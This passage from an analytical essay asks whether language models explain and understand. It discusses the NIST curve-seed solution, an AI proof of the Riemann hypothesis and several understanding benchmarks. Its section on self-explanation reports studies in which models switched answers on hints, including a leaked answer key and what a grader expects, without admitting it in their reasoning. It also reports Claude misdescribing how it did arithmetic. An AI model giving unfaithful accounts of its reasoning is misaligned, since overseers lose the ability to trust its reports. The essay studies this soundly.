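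A score of 64.6 partly reflects how clearly the answers state causal links, so it does not mean that 35% of the explanations were false. An answer loses points if it leaves an obvious step to the reader, while a false link can pass if the text states it plainly. The grader also came from the same company as the winning model, which may have biased the scores in that model's favor. Still, abandoning the premise is a fault in a counterfactual explanation by any standard, because a model that starts with a world without smartphones and ends up describing people checking their phones is no longer answering the question.

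## Have AI systems found new explanations in science and mathematics?

At least one AI system has found a new explanation. In October 2026 a language model worked out where some unexplained numbers in a US cryptography standard came from, and anyone with a computer can check its answer. The most famous AI results of that autumn were mathematical proofs, and a proof can show that a theorem is true without showing why. In laboratory science it is often hard to tell how much of an idea came from the model.

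The Algorithmic Bridge's *Harvard and MIT Study* discusses the orbit experiment by Vafa and colleagues by contrasting Kepler, who found a pattern in the planets' orbits, with Newton, who explained it. Mathematicians also prove results, which gives them a certainty that patterns in data can't provide, but a proof isn't necessarily an explanation.

### Where the curve seeds came from

Many digital signatures, which show that a website or program really comes from its supposed source, follow a standard called ECDSA. It relies on elliptic curves. According to Cook (2026), in *Cloud of suspicion lifted from NIST curves*, the curves that people distrusted have the form

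y² = x³ − 3x + b (mod p)

where p is a large prime number and "mod p" means that only the remainder after division by p counts. As far as anyone knows, nearly every value of b is safe. But someone who knew of a rare class of weak curves could choose b to get one of them.

The National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) adopted the curves in 2000. To show that nobody had chosen b directly, it published a 160-bit number, called a seed, for each curve. A hash function scrambles the seed into a number that determines b, and nobody can work out which seed would produce a particular b. But the seeds came from the National Security Agency (NSA) without explanation, and the agency could have tried many seeds until one gave a weak curve. This suspicion was plausible because the agency had put a backdoor in another standard.

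In 2014 the cryptographer Daniel Bernstein asked Jerry Solinas of the NSA about the seeds. Solinas said he had made them by hashing a joke, but could not remember its exact words. Anthropic's *Claude reveals ECDSA curve origins* (2026) gives his best recollection as something like "Give Bob and Jerry a raise." Solinas died in early 2023. Later that year the cryptography engineer Filippo Valsorda, in *Announcing the $12k NIST Elliptic Curves Seeds Bounty*, offered $12,288 for the exact words. People tried many jokes, but none produced the seeds.

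In October 2026 an employee of Anthropic, an AI company, gave the problem to an internal version of Claude, its language model. The employee did not mention the joke, as Faridi (2026), in *Anthropic’s Claude AI Resolves Decades-Old Mystery Of NIST Elliptic Curve Seeds*, reports, and Claude needed less than half an hour. Owen (2026), in *What the solved NIST P-256 seed mystery means*, summarizes the company's account of the steps:

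1. Claude guessed that the seeds came from an ordinary random number generator of the 1990s. It wrote a program to test whether pieces of each seed looked like consecutive outputs of one.
2. In some seeds, the first bit of every 32-bit piece was zero. This would happen by chance once in 5,810 times. A common generator called lrand48 always leaves that bit empty, because it returns only 31 bits of a 48-bit internal number.
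3. The generator calculates each internal number from the one before, and the calculation works just as well backward. In the seeds of the best-known curves, less of each output had survived, so Claude first used a standard algorithm to recover the missing bits.
4. Running the generator backward led to starting values that were clock times, in seconds since 1970. For these curves, they all fell between May 1997 and April 1998.

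The step in item 3 is

next number = (25,214,903,917 × current number + 11) mod 2⁴⁸

so the starting value determines everything that follows. The NSA's program evidently started the generator from the clock, took 20 bytes at a time as a candidate seed, and skipped candidates that gave an unusable curve. Valsorda (2026), in *The NIST Elliptic Curves Seeds Bounty Has Been Claimed*, wrote a separate version of this program to check the claim. It reproduced the published seeds.

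| Curve | When the program started (UTC) | Position of the published seed | Usable seeds skipped before it |
|---|---|---|---|
| P-192 | May 18, 1997, 14:45:34 | 139th | 0 |
| P-521 | August 8, 1997, 01:12:04 | 1,136th | 0 |
| P-256 | August 16, 1997, 01:52:34 | 1,842nd | 1 |
| P-384 | August 30, 1997, 14:50:08 | 2,688th | 0 |
| P-224 | April 3, 1998, 12:52:07 | 7,026th | 3 |

A coincidence is practically impossible. Two years contain about 63 million seconds. If each second could start a run of 8,000 candidates, there would be about 500 billion possible seeds, out of 2¹⁶⁰ numbers of that length. The chance that a number from some other source would match one of those seeds is less than one in a trillion trillion trillion.

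This is an explanation by the essay's standard. It identifies a cause and implies what would otherwise have happened. If someone had started the program a second later, the P-256 seed would have been different, and Valsorda's code can calculate what it would have been. The account is also hard to vary in Deutsch's sense, because changing the clock time by one second breaks the match.

It also answers the question that made people care about the seeds, which was whether the NSA had used them to choose a weak curve. The most worrying method of doing so, which Bernstein and Tanja Lange had described, needed about 2⁷⁰ seeds to choose from. Valsorda calculates that an NSA employee who could pick any second in 1997 or 1998, and any of the first 16 suitable candidates after it, would have had only about 2³⁰, too few for the method to work.

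Some details remain unexplained. The program skipped about half of the seeds that seem usable, and Valsorda tried several explanations, but none fit. Four seeds from another group of curves, which hardly anyone uses, lead back to February 1984, long before the others. Doubling the clock times gives April 17, 1998 instead, and Anthropic suggests that the program may have halved the clock. Deutsch warns about this kind of adjustment, although the new date is only two weeks after the one for P-224.

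Cook is less impressed by the method. He writes that the search took a lot of brute force, and that even coming up with possibilities to check was "sorta brute force at a higher level of abstraction." That may be fair, but the description also fits Popper's account of how people reach good theories. The important step here was guessing the right kind of generator, which people looking for a joke had not done.

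The case also tests the weaker version of the essay's point about probability, that a model trained to continue texts will tend to give the usual answer. The usual answer here was the joke, which came from the man who made the seeds and had been online for years, so Claude had very likely seen it in training. Claude tried a different answer, which was correct.

Still, Claude explained one past event with a kind of generator that programmers have known for decades, and it did not need a new concept or law. People chose the problem, and Valsorda credits ten Anthropic employees with the solution, so Claude did not work alone. The answer was nonetheless new, and people could check it by comparing the seeds, without having to judge whether it sounded plausible.

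### When a proof explains

Mathematical explanations don't name causes, so philosophers have had to say what else distinguishes them. Marc Lange uses an example from a calculator keypad, where the digits 1 to 9 form a square. Typing the three digits of any row, column or diagonal in order and then in reverse gives a number divisible by 37. The top row gives 789987, and one diagonal gives 159951.

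There are only 16 of these numbers, so one can prove this by dividing each of them. The proof is perfectly sound, but it makes the result look like a coincidence. A better proof uses the fact that the three digits are always evenly spaced, and so have the form a, a + d and a + 2d. The six-digit number is then

111,111a + 12,210d = 1,221 × (91a + 10d)

and 1,221 is 33 × 37. Every number of this kind is divisible by 37 because its digits are evenly spaced, and the keypad matters only because its lines have that property. Lange argues that people see a proof as explanatory when it traces a striking feature of the result, here that all 16 numbers share a factor, to a similar feature of the setup.

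Mark Steiner proposed in 1978 that an explanatory proof depends on a characteristic property of the things it is about, so that one can change the property and see how the theorem changes. The second proof also passes this test. The digits 1, 3 and 5 are evenly spaced but do not lie on a line of the keypad, and the same proof shows that 135531 is divisible by 37 (it equals 37 × 3,663). Dividing each of the sixteen keypad numbers by 37 would not show this.

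### The Riemann hypothesis

The Riemann hypothesis, which Bernhard Riemann stated in 1859, concerns how regularly prime numbers thin out. Mathematicians have a formula that estimates how many primes there are up to a number x. If the hypothesis is true, then for every x from 2,657 upward the estimate is wrong by less than

√x × ln(x) / (8π)

There are about 37.6 billion primes below a trillion, and this bound keeps the error under 1.1 million.

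On November 20, 2026, Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, announced a proof of the Riemann hypothesis found with Claude. It consists of about 17 million lines in Lean, a language that lets a computer check every step. *The fallout from the proof of the Riemann hypothesis* (Yates, 2026) reports that by the next day the organizations behind Lean had confirmed the proof and other mathematicians had run it independently. They used several checking programs, in case one had a bug, and made sure that the code stated the Riemann hypothesis itself and not an easier variant.

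Alpöge did not release a version for people to read. Landymore (2026), in *Human Mathematicians Can’t Understand the AI Proof of the Riemann Hypothesis*, reports that Alpöge first said the written proof was more than 250,000 pages long, then admitted that he was joking and the real figure was 60,000, most of which he guessed was unnecessary. McBurnett (2026), in *After the heroes*, notes that no human has read all of the code, and quotes the mathematician Kevin Buzzard: "At the minute, we don't even know why the theorem is true."

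Buzzard's remark has a precise meaning in this case. The Riemann hypothesis concerns the zeta function, whose zeros (the inputs where it equals 0) determine the errors in the estimate of the primes. If the hypothesis is true, all the zeros that matter lie on a single line. In 1936 Harold Davenport and Hans Heilbronn described a function that has the same kind of symmetry as zeta but some zeros off the line. Any proof of the hypothesis must therefore use a property that zeta has and their function lacks.

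The obvious candidate is that zeta can be written as a product with one factor for each prime, while Davenport and Heilbronn's function can't. An explanatory proof in Steiner's sense would show how this property, or another, forces the zeros onto the line, and where the argument fails for their function. The 17 million lines must contain that information in some form, but nobody has yet extracted it.

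In *AI's Riemann "proof" is an empty triumph*, Silvia De Toffoli and Eamon Duede argue that mathematicians value a proof because they can grasp and share its ideas, and can check it without trusting anyone. A formal proof that no human can follow provides certainty but not understanding. They think the flood of such proofs should lead mathematicians to reconsider what they want from a proof.

They are right about what is missing, but "empty" is too strong. Yates points out that mathematicians have proved hundreds of results of the form "If the Riemann hypothesis is ..." A proof of the hypothesis would establish the conclusions of all these results at once. People who know that a statement is true can also stop looking for counterexamples and concentrate on why it holds.

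An AI proof of the quasi-Riemann hypothesis shows that not all AI proofs have this problem. The quasi-Riemann hypothesis is weaker than the Riemann hypothesis because it allows larger errors in the estimate of the number of primes up to x. The Riemann hypothesis limits the error to roughly x to the power ½, while the quasi-Riemann hypothesis requires only some fixed power below 1. Quanta Magazine's *AI Proved the Quasi-Riemann Hypothesis. What Happens Now?* (October 2026) reports that human experts had unpacked the proof, and that one mathematician called its implications "staggering."

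The full hypothesis implies the weaker one, so after November 20 the October result no longer added to what was known to be true. The October proof is still useful because mathematicians can follow it and perhaps use its ideas elsewhere.

Terence Tao anticipated this situation in a lecture at the International Congress of Mathematicians that summer, which McBurnett quotes. He said that mathematicians should care less about who proves a result first and more about digesting proofs. The last stage of digestion gives a theorem "its right proof rather than its first proof." First proofs by humans have often been long and ugly too. The Riemann proof may contain an idea that someone can state in a page, or it may consist only of a vast number of separate cases, like the 16 divisions.

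These proofs are mixed evidence for the claim that language models cannot explain. No earlier text contained them, so a program that could only repeat existing text would not have produced them. Alpöge says that "Claude far outpaced me near the finish line," which suggests that the model supplied much of the argument, but outsiders can't measure how much he contributed. De Toffoli and Duede mention a similar dispute in September over how much humans had contributed to OpenAI's proof on the Navier–Stokes equations, which describe how fluids move. Finding a valid argument is also different from knowing which part of it matters. A better test of whether a model can explain the Riemann hypothesis would be to ask it why the proof fails for Davenport and Heilbronn's function, and to have a number theorist judge the answer.

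### A mechanism in the laboratory

As late as June 2025, RAND's *We'll Be Arguing for Years* found no case of a language model turning its training text into a new conceptual discovery. Its standard for such a discovery was the chemist August Kekulé's realization, after dreaming of a snake eating its own tail, that benzene molecules are rings.

A case from earlier that year comes closer than most. Phages, the viruses that infect bacteria, have a head that holds their DNA and a tail that attaches to certain bacteria. Some stretches of bacterial DNA can build their own heads but not tails, yet nearly identical copies appear in very different species. José Penadés and his colleagues at Imperial College London had spent years finding out how these copies spread. Their experiments showed that the heads join tails from various phages, and that each kind of tail lets the DNA enter different bacteria.

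Before publishing their finding, the researchers put the question to Google's AI co-scientist, a group of agents built on the company's Gemini model. After two days it returned a ranked list of hypotheses, with the correct one first. The experiments had already been done and the answer was not public, so this was close to a blind test.

However, New Scientist reported that the researchers had given the system their own 2023 paper, which had already shown that these pieces of DNA take tails from phages. The system still had to see that the tails could come from phages of other species, and that this would solve the puzzle. That was a real step, but a much smaller one than it would have been without the paper. People had also noticed the puzzle, worked out most of the background and done every experiment. The co-scientist proposed a mechanism, and only the laboratory results could show that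 it was correct and not just the most plausible on the list.

### Finding hidden rules

Tests with invented laws avoid hints of this kind, because nobody can have published the answer. Tianshi Zheng and colleagues released one in 2025, *NewtonBench*, with 324 tasks from 12 areas of physics. They altered known laws. For example, gravity might weaken with a different power of the distance, so reciting Newton's formula would give the wrong answer. The model has to choose experiments in a simulation, look at the results and state the law.

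The best models of the time could do this in simple cases. Their success rate fell steeply as the systems became more complicated, and even a little noise in the measurements lowered it a lot. Giving the stronger models a tool for running code sometimes made them worse, apparently because they used it to refine an early formula when they should have kept experimenting.

Another 2025 test, *LLM-SRBench*, by Parshin Shojaee and colleagues, had models find equations from data. Some problems used textbook equations rewritten in unfamiliar forms, and others used equations containing invented terms. The best method found the correct form of the equation in 31.5% of cases.

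Newer models have long since replaced the ones that got these scores, and scores on a related test, ARC-AGI-3, have risen fast. It consists of small computer games without instructions. The player has to find out what each action does, what the aim is and how to reach it. When the ARC Prize Foundation released the test in March 2026, humans could solve every game and the leading models scored under 1%. By November, OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra scored 70.3% on the standard setup. The commentator Zvi Mowshowitz reported 79% for Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2. Astra reached 100% with a setup adapted for OpenAI's models, though some of the credit for that score belongs to the people who adapted the setup.

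A player of such a game learns by intervening, so a model that scores 79% must be good at choosing informative actions and working out rules from the results. But a player can win without stating the rules, and a high score doesn't show whether the model could answer questions about a game with one rule changed. *NewtonBench* requires the model to state the law itself, so it is a closer test of explanation, though the range of possible laws is narrower.

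Like the olympiad problems, all these tests differ from research in that somebody has made sure there is a rule to find.

### Collins on frontier science

Harry Collins, a sociologist who has studied physicists at work for decades, thinks this difference is decisive. In *LLMs can't do frontier science because they can't invent new language*, he recalls BACON, a program that people in the 1980s said had rediscovered Kepler's laws. BACON only found a pattern in data that already fitted the laws, whereas Kepler had to decide which observations counted and separate them from noise.

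Collins accepts that computers can make discoveries in closed domains, where the data are clean or the rules are fixed, including some that no human could make. He counts mathematics among these domains, along with much of molecular biology, where scientists agree on what exists and mostly lack the resources to work through it all. But elsewhere, he argues, scientists have to settle what to look for and what counts as a result, and they do this as members of a group that invents new language for unforeseen problems. He thinks intelligence belongs to such groups rather than to individual brains.

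*Large Language Models and Scientific Discourse* (Collins and Thorne, 2026) supports this with a study of gravitational-wave physicists. Collins sent them a paper by a physics professor that attacked the standard type of detector. It looked professional, and one physicist praised its text, equations and figures. But the physicists decided not to follow it up, because they had never heard of the journal or the author, he had few scientific achievements, and the paper read to them like a typical crank attack on relativity. Much of this judgment was tacit knowledge that physicists acquire in conversation during their training, and a model that learns from published text has no access to those conversations.

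When a scientific question is new, the written record is thin and often misleading, so a model that relies on it can't identify which of two papers experts dismiss. But several of the physicists' reasons concern written facts that a model with a search tool could look up, such as the author's record and the journal's pattern of citations.

Collins and Thorne also say that language models "cannot or do not currently access" spoken discussion among experts. Only "cannot" would imply a limit set by the models' design, because otherwise a laboratory could let a model listen to its meetings. Collins and Thorne count emails and text messages as a continuation of conversation between people who know each other, so part of this discussion already exists as text. They would still deny that reading it makes a model a member of the group. But they do not present the limit as permanent, and they say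 that their argument is not proof against "tomorrow's unforeseeable developments."

Collins and Thorne's account of past progress is weaker. In 2023 ChatGPT failed an altered version of the Monty Hall problem, a famous puzzle about a game show, because it gave the answer to the original. About a year later, models got it right. Collins and Thorne attribute this to people writing about the altered puzzle or engineers adding a correction by hand, rather than to better reasoning. They then invented a new version, on which models and humans gave starkly different answers, and predicted that models would soon catch up in the same way.

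That may be what happened with the puzzle, but it can't account for results where no written answer existed. The olympiad organizers had kept their problems secret. Nobody had written that the curve seeds came from a clock, and what had been written about them was misleading. Collins could reply that the seeds are a closed problem, since everyone agreed on the data and on what would count as a solution. That is true, but it means his objection applies only to finding explanations where people have not yet agreed on what needs explaining.

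### Relativity from the physics of 1911

Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind has proposed a test that would address this question. Researchers would train a system only on what people knew in 1911 and see whether it could derive general relativity, which Einstein completed in 1915.

The date is well chosen. By 1911 physicists had special relativity, and Einstein had already argued that a person in a closed box can't tell gravity from acceleration. Mathematicians had worked out the geometry of curved spaces, and astronomers knew that Mercury's orbit shifts slightly more than Newton's theory predicts. But nobody had combined these into a theory in which mass bends space-time. A system that did so would have found one of the best explanations in science, which is also the essay's example of an improbable theory.

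The system would also have to notice that something was wrong with existing physics. Physicists at the time described electricity and magnetism with fields but still treated gravity as a force acting across empty space. Einstein found this split unacceptable, but most physicists tolerated it, and the mismatch between Mercury's predicted and observed orbit was small enough to attribute to something else. Asking the system for "a new theory of gravity that treats it as curvature" would give away most of the discovery, so it would be a much harder test to ask only what is unsatisfactory about current physics.

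There are practical problems as well. Far less text survives from before 1911 than companies use to train a model today, so a system might fail because it had too little training data. Later material could get into that data through a wrong date or a modern introduction to an old book. And if the system produces a thousand theories, the person who picks one out must not already know which is right.

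A clean success would be very strong evidence that a model can find a deep explanation, but a failure would be only weak evidence that it can't, because almost every physicist alive in 1911 would have failed too.

David Deutsch had long doubted that large language models create explanations. In a public conversation in Berlin in September 2025, Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, asked him to imagine that a future model, GPT-8, had worked out a theory of quantum gravity and could tell the story of how it did so, including which problems it had been thinking about and why it had chosen them. Deutsch said he thought that would convince him, and Altman accepted this as the test.

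The model's account of how it reached a theory matters because it could find a correct theory just by trying vast numbers of equations. A model that can identify what was wrong with the old theories has done the part of the work that Einstein did before he had any equations. But such an account is easy to invent afterward, and scientists themselves tidy up their accounts of how they got an idea. Kekulé told his story about dreaming of a snake some 25 years after he published the structure of benzene. To rely on the model's account, an examiner would need its working notes from before it had the answer.

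No result up to December 2026 meets this standard. A person chose the question in the seeds case, and Riemann posed his question in 1859.

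## When a language model gives an explanation, does it understand it?

Someone can accept that Claude found where the curve seeds came from and still deny that it understood its answer. On this view, language models produce the words of explanations, sometimes new and correct ones, without the capacity that the same words would show in a person. This is the strongest position left to Chomsky's side, because no single good answer can refute it. It also fits his distinction between competence and performance, since he had already conceded in 2023 that programs could surpass people in performance.

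The evidence is mixed. Models often fail to apply rules they can state correctly, and their accounts of their own reasoning are often incomplete or wrong. But researchers who examined the inside of networks have found that some answers depend on internal steps that imitation alone would not require.

### Parrots and memorizing students

The usual image for this view is the "stochastic parrot," where "stochastic" means governed by chance. Emily Bender, Timnit Gebru, Angelina McMillan-Major and Margaret Mitchell introduced it in a 2021 paper on the risks of language models. They described a model as stitching together pieces of language according to how they usually combine, "without any reference to meaning."

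The image of a language model as a stochastic parrot no longer fits if taken literally. *LLMs are not stochastic parrots* (2026) reports tests in which models had to write by invented rules of grammar. Some models put the ending "-qw" on too many words, as in "After schoolqw, they walkedqw home togetherqw." They can't have copied this from anywhere. They were extending a pattern too far, like a child who says "feeled." A model tended to keep to one strategy within an attempt, but could use a different one in the next.

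Melanie Mitchell, a computer scientist at the Santa Fe Institute (not the Margaret Mitchell of the parrot paper), defends a more careful version. In *Jagged Intelligence* (The Yale Review, June 2026), she argued that models' apparent understanding of language does not mean they understand it as humans do. Her main evidence is that their abilities are uneven. Researchers at Apple found that adding irrelevant remarks to problems made several models do much worse. In one problem, Oliver picks 44 kiwis on Friday, 58 on Saturday and twice Friday's number on Sunday, but five of Sunday's kiwis are a bit smaller than average. Their size doesn't affect the total, which is 190. Mitchell also cites a 2018 network that was very accurate at spotting dangerous skin lesions, partly because photographs of dangerous lesions more often included a ruler.

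In Quanta Magazine's *Are We Thinking Correctly About AI Intelligence?* (2026), Mitchell compared such cases to a student who has memorized a textbook solution and is lost when the problem changes slightly. She called this "performance without competence." A chatbot can write a coherent short story, she said, but often fails in strange ways when asked questions about it. Deep understanding might mean being able to use an idea in many different ways. She also allowed that a system is creative if it joins two distant areas of mathematics and the result works, so she doesn't deny that models can produce something new.

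Mitchell adds that people have bodies, seek out information and care about the consequences of what they do, whereas a language model has no body or desires of its own. These are real differences, but it isn't obvious why lacking a body would make a model miscount kiwis. Her point about using an idea in many ways is easier to test.

### Defining without applying

*Potemkin Understanding in Large Language Models* (Mancoridis, Vafa and colleagues, 2025) argues that exams work for people because people misunderstand things in a limited number of systematic ways. Someone who thinks a haiku has lines of five, eight and five syllables will get every haiku wrong in the same way, so a few questions are enough to expose the mistake. If models misunderstand things in other ways, they could pass the same exam without understanding the concept. The paper calls this Potemkin understanding, after Potemkin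 villages, which were fronts with nothing behind them.

"Potemkin Understanding in Large Language Models" reports a test in which seven models defined 32 concepts from literature, game theory and the psychology of bias. Of their definitions, 94.2% were judged correct. The models then had to use the concepts they had defined correctly. GPT-4o, for example, clearly explained the ABAB rhyme scheme, in which alternate lines rhyme. But when it had to complete an ABAB poem, it offered "soft" to rhyme with "out." Asked whether the result rhymed, it correctly said no.

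| Task, after a correct definition | Rate as published | Share of answers that were wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Say whether an example fits the concept | 0.55 | about 28% |
| Produce an example | 0.40 | 40% |
| Edit an example so that it fits or stops fitting | 0.40 | 40% |

For the first task, the researchers doubled the share of wrong answers to get the published rate. Guessing would get half the answers wrong, so a rate of 1 means the model did no better than guessing.

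They also tested whether models were consistent. A model produced an example of a concept, and in a separate conversation it had to say whether that was an example of the concept. GPT-4o contradicted itself about 32% of the time, but o3-mini, which reasons before it answers, did so less than 2% of the time. In another test, models wrote new questions, answered them and graded their own answers. Models that reason first did no better than the others on this test. In one case, Claude wrote a question about two people whose great-grandfathers were brothers, correctly answered that they were third cousins, then marked the answer wrong.

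A post on the forum LessWrong, *Let's look at another LLMs lack true understanding paper*, objects that Mancoridis and colleagues did not test people on the tasks they gave the models. They assume that a person who can define a concept can use it, but students often memorize definitions for an exam. The missing comparison is a serious gap, because many economics students could define a Nash equilibrium and still fail to construct a game that has one. But it is hard to imagine an English speaker who explains rhyme correctly and then rhymes "soft" with "out." Some of the models' failures are therefore unlike human ones, but the study can't show how many.

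The models also got most of the answers right. The results are a good reason not to assume that a model can use a concept because it can define it correctly, especially when the definition is in thousands of textbooks. But they don't show that the models could only define the concepts.

### The same test on newer models

Beger, Yi and Mitchell (2026), in *PotARCin*, applied the idea to newer models and to rules that no textbook defines. (Mitchell is again Melanie Mitchell.) They used 400 puzzles from a well-known collection, ARC-AGI-1. Each puzzle shows a few pairs of colored grids, and the solver has to work out the rule that turns the first grid of each pair into the second. Normally, the solver only applies the rule to one new grid. Beger and colleagues added five tasks:

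- Write a computer program that carries out the rule.
- Judge whether each of five new pairs follows it.
- Make up a new pair that follows it.
- Repair a pair that breaks it.
- Work backward from the second grid to a possible first one.

Five leading models, including GPT-5.4, Gemini 3.1 Pro and Claude Opus 4.6, solved between 63% and 89% of the puzzles in the normal way, but passed all five extra tasks on only 21% to 58%. No model passed all five on more than 8% of the 50 puzzles that the researchers made themselves.

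Part of the drop comes from requiring a model to pass all five tasks. A model that passed each task 85% of the time, independently, would pass all five only 44% of the time. The researchers also mostly ran the models with little reasoning, to save money, and gave no formal test to people. To see how much the variety of tasks mattered, they retested GPT-5.4 on 20 puzzles where it had passed every task. It failed at least once in 25.5% of trials with five different tasks, and in 20.2% of trials with the same task repeated five times. Most of these failures therefore look like ordinary unreliability, and a smaller share look like differences in how well the model applies a rule from one task to another.

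Beger and colleagues conclude that models "frequently contradict" rules they have stated correctly. When a model had written a correct program but got another task wrong, the program's output matched the wrong answer only 21% of the time. But a correct program's output will rarely match a wrong answer, so this figure would be low whatever caused the mistake. The model also did each task in a new conversation and could not see its program. The figure does rule out that the models were consistently following a mistaken rule.

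Defining was the easy part in the 2025 study, but on the 50 new puzzles, writing the program was the hardest task, with success rates of 6% to 25%. Working backward was the easiest, at 29% to 71%. Part of this difference comes from stricter marking, because a program had to work on many grids. But it also fits a simple explanation of both studies, which is that models recall the definition of a haiku but have to work out the rule of a new puzzle. Models are not especially good at producing the right words when they have no definition to recall.

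Models sometimes fail to follow a rule given in the prompt. *Rethinking Evaluation for Principled Generalization Using a Kripkean Challenge* (2026) describes a test in which Llama-3.1-70B, a 2024 model, had to say whether all the numbers in a list were positive. Its instructions were to assume that they were, read from left to right, and change its answer at the first exception. The instructions helped with shorter lists, but accuracy collapsed as the lists grew longer.

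Much stronger models are still better at identifying a rule than at carrying it out. *ICLWorld* (2026) tests agents that have to follow a rule while they use a computer or control a robot. Before acting, GPT-6 Astra correctly answered 97.3% of multiple-choice questions about the rule in the computer tasks and 98.0% in the robot tasks, but it then succeeded in only 57.7% of the computer runs and 19.6% of the robot runs. The robot result is weak evidence about understanding, since a person can know every rule of tennis and still play badly, but the computer result is harder to explain that way.

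### Can a model explain its own answer?

Users can also ask a model to explain how it reached an answer. Sarkar (2024), in *Large Language Models Cannot Explain Themselves*, argued that the replies only look like explanations. The model runs again and predicts a suitable reply, as it would to any other request. A real explanation would have to draw on the training data, the network's adjustable numbers or the internal values that led to the first answer, and Sarkar holds that the model has no access to these. He calls such replies "exoplanations" because they come from outside the process they describe.

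People who trust these replies can get into trouble. Lawyers in New York submitted a brief citing court cases that ChatGPT had made up. They had tried to check the cases by asking ChatGPT, which replied that they were real.

Sarkar's claim that an accurate reply is impossible goes too far. When a transformer writes its second reply, it can use both the words of the question and first answer and the internal values computed from them. It may therefore have access to some information about how it reached the answer. Researchers have to test whether models use that information accurately.

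*Lie to Me* (Young, 2026) measured how often a model's written reasoning leaves out something that changed its answer. Young gave 498 multiple-choice questions to 12 models that are free to download. He then asked the same questions with a hint that pointed to a wrong answer, such as a remark that a Stanford professor favored it. If a model switched to that answer, Young counted the hint as the cause and checked whether the reasoning acknowledged it.

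Hints given in words changed 10,276 answers. Young used two methods to look for acknowledgments of these hints. In one, Claude Sonnet 4 judged whether the reasoning depended on the hint. In the other, a program searched for telltale words, and a panel of three models decided the unclear cases.

| What the hint said | Left out, according to Claude Sonnet 4 | Left out, according to the word search and panel |
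|---|---|---|
| You chose this answer in an earlier conversation | 64.5% | 31.4% |
| A Stanford professor believes this is the answer | 46.1% | 2.7% |
| The question's data tags list this as the answer | 30.1% | 39.6% |
| The automatic grader expects this answer | 22.3% | 19.4% |
| Someone got this answer from the key without permission | 20.6% | 11.6% |
| All five | 30.3% | 17.4% |

The two methods disagree most about the professor. A model can mention the professor and then present the answer as its own conclusion. A word search counts this as an acknowledgment, but a judge who asks what the reasoning relied on may not. The exact rate depends on how strict the standard is, but by either method the models did not acknowledge what decided their answer in many cases. A rougher word search found signs of the hint in about 88% of the reasoning but only 29% of the final answers, which are the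 part users see.

Young reports that in an earlier study, from 2025, models acknowledged hints much less often than in his own, 25% of the time for Claude 3.7 Sonnet and 39% for DeepSeek-R1. He got 75% for DeepSeek-R1, perhaps because his hints were more explicit.

*Is Chain-of-Thought Really Not Explainability?* (2025) argues that written reasoning can be faithful without mentioning the hint. An account can indeed be incomplete without being false, as when someone gives three real reasons for taking a job and forgets a fourth. But by Woodward's standard, an explanation of an answer has to include what the answer depended on. Young's experiment identifies only one such factor, the hint, without which the model would have answered differently.

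### Looking inside

Researchers can also examine a network's internal values without having to trust what the model writes. Mitchell told Quanta Magazine that this kind of research could show what AI systems can and can't do, though she doubts anyone has found the right way to do it yet.

In an early example from 2022, Kenneth Li and colleagues trained a small transformer on lists of moves from the board game Othello. A player in Othello captures a line of the opponent's disks by trapping it between two of their own. The lists gave only the names of squares, with no picture of the board and no rules. The network learned to predict legal moves, which depend on which player holds each square at that point in the game.

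The researchers then trained probes to read the state of each square from the network's internal values. Like the probes for grammar and gravity, these showed only that the information was there. To test whether the network used it, the researchers altered the internal values until the probe's output showed that a disk had changed color. The network's predictions mostly changed to moves that would be legal on the altered board. This worked even for boards that cannot occur in a real game, so the network can't have memorized their legal moves. It was using something like a board to work out its moves, although it was trained only to predict the next item in a list.

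Othello has few rules, and the network was tiny. In 2025, researchers at Anthropic applied a related method to Claude 3.5 Haiku, a commercial language model:

1. They built a more readable stand-in for parts of the network out of "features," each of which tends to respond to one recognizable thing, such as Texas.
2. For a single prompt, they traced which features strengthened which others on the way to the answer.
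3. They changed those features in the original network and checked whether the answer changed as the trace predicted.

In one prompt, the researchers asked the model for the capital of the state that contains Dallas. The model answered "Austin," and the trace ran from Dallas to Texas to Austin. When the researchers replaced the features for Texas with those for California, the model answered "Sacramento," although the prompt still said Dallas. The trace also contained a direct link from Dallas to Austin, so the model was combining a two-step inference with rote association.

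State capitals are facts, not causes, so this is a long way from explaining why an apple falls. The researchers also said their method gave them a satisfying picture for only about a quarter of the prompts they tried. Vafa and colleagues' work with simulated planets showed that a network can predict well even when much of what it has learned fails to carry over to a related task. But the two studies count against the general claim that there is nothing behind the words, because in both, the network had an intermediate step that nobody programmed, and changing that step changed the answer accordingly.

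The Anthropic researchers also looked at how Claude adds 36 and 59. One set of features estimated the rough size of the sum, while another calculated that the last digit was 5, and together they gave 95. When asked how it got the answer, Claude said that it had added 6 and 9, carried the 1 and added the tens. This is the method taught in schools, but Claude had not used it.

### People do this too

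People also overrate their understanding of ordinary mechanisms. Many who are sure they know how a zipper works find they can't explain it step by step. They can be wrong about their own reasons as well. A shopper may take the nearest of several identical shirts and sincerely say they chose it for its quality. In the Quanta interview program, the physicist Janna Levin said she could not report how she was constructing the sentence she was speaking.

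Sam Altman joked in December 2022, "i am a stochastic parrot, and so r u." *Simulated Reasoning is Reasoning* (2026) makes a more serious comparison between some of what these models do and people's fast, intuitive thinking, and calls it odd to expect flawless reasoning on problems that would defeat most people. This is a fair reply when models make mistakes that people also make, but it doesn't cover the rhyme for "out" or the small kiwis. Mitchell adds that models lack a sense of when to be unsure, whereas people who try to explain a zipper usually notice where they get stuck.

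Sarkar himself points out that people rarely mention neurons when they explain what they did, and that their explanations still serve everyday needs. If a friend says she left a party because she was tired, we can accept that without knowing what happened in her brain. But if she would have stayed had her former husband not walked in, her explanation is wrong. People can leave out the mechanism when they explain their actions, but they have to name what made the difference. A model that omits the professor's opinion from its explanation has failed to do this.

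### Explaining the world without explaining oneself

People can explain the world well even when they can't accurately explain their own thinking. A doctor who correctly explains a fever may have no idea how she came to think of the diagnosis. Similarly, Claude's account of carrying the 1 is a good explanation of why 36 and 59 make 95, even though Claude didn't add them that way. Readers can check the arithmetic without knowing anything about the network, just as Valsorda could check the origin of the curve seeds by running his own program.

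Sometimes, though, the two failures occur together. Young's hints always pointed to a wrong answer. If a model changed its answer on a chemistry question because of the professor's hint and didn't mention the professor, it gave reasons for a false answer. Without the hint, it would have given reasons for a different one. Its chemistry was then easy to vary in Deutsch's sense, because the model could adapt it to whichever answer it was going to give. That makes it a poor explanation, regardless of what happened inside the network.

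Unreliable self-reports are also a problem for the test that Deutsch and Altman agreed on, which relies partly on a model's own story.

### What would separate understanding from imitation?

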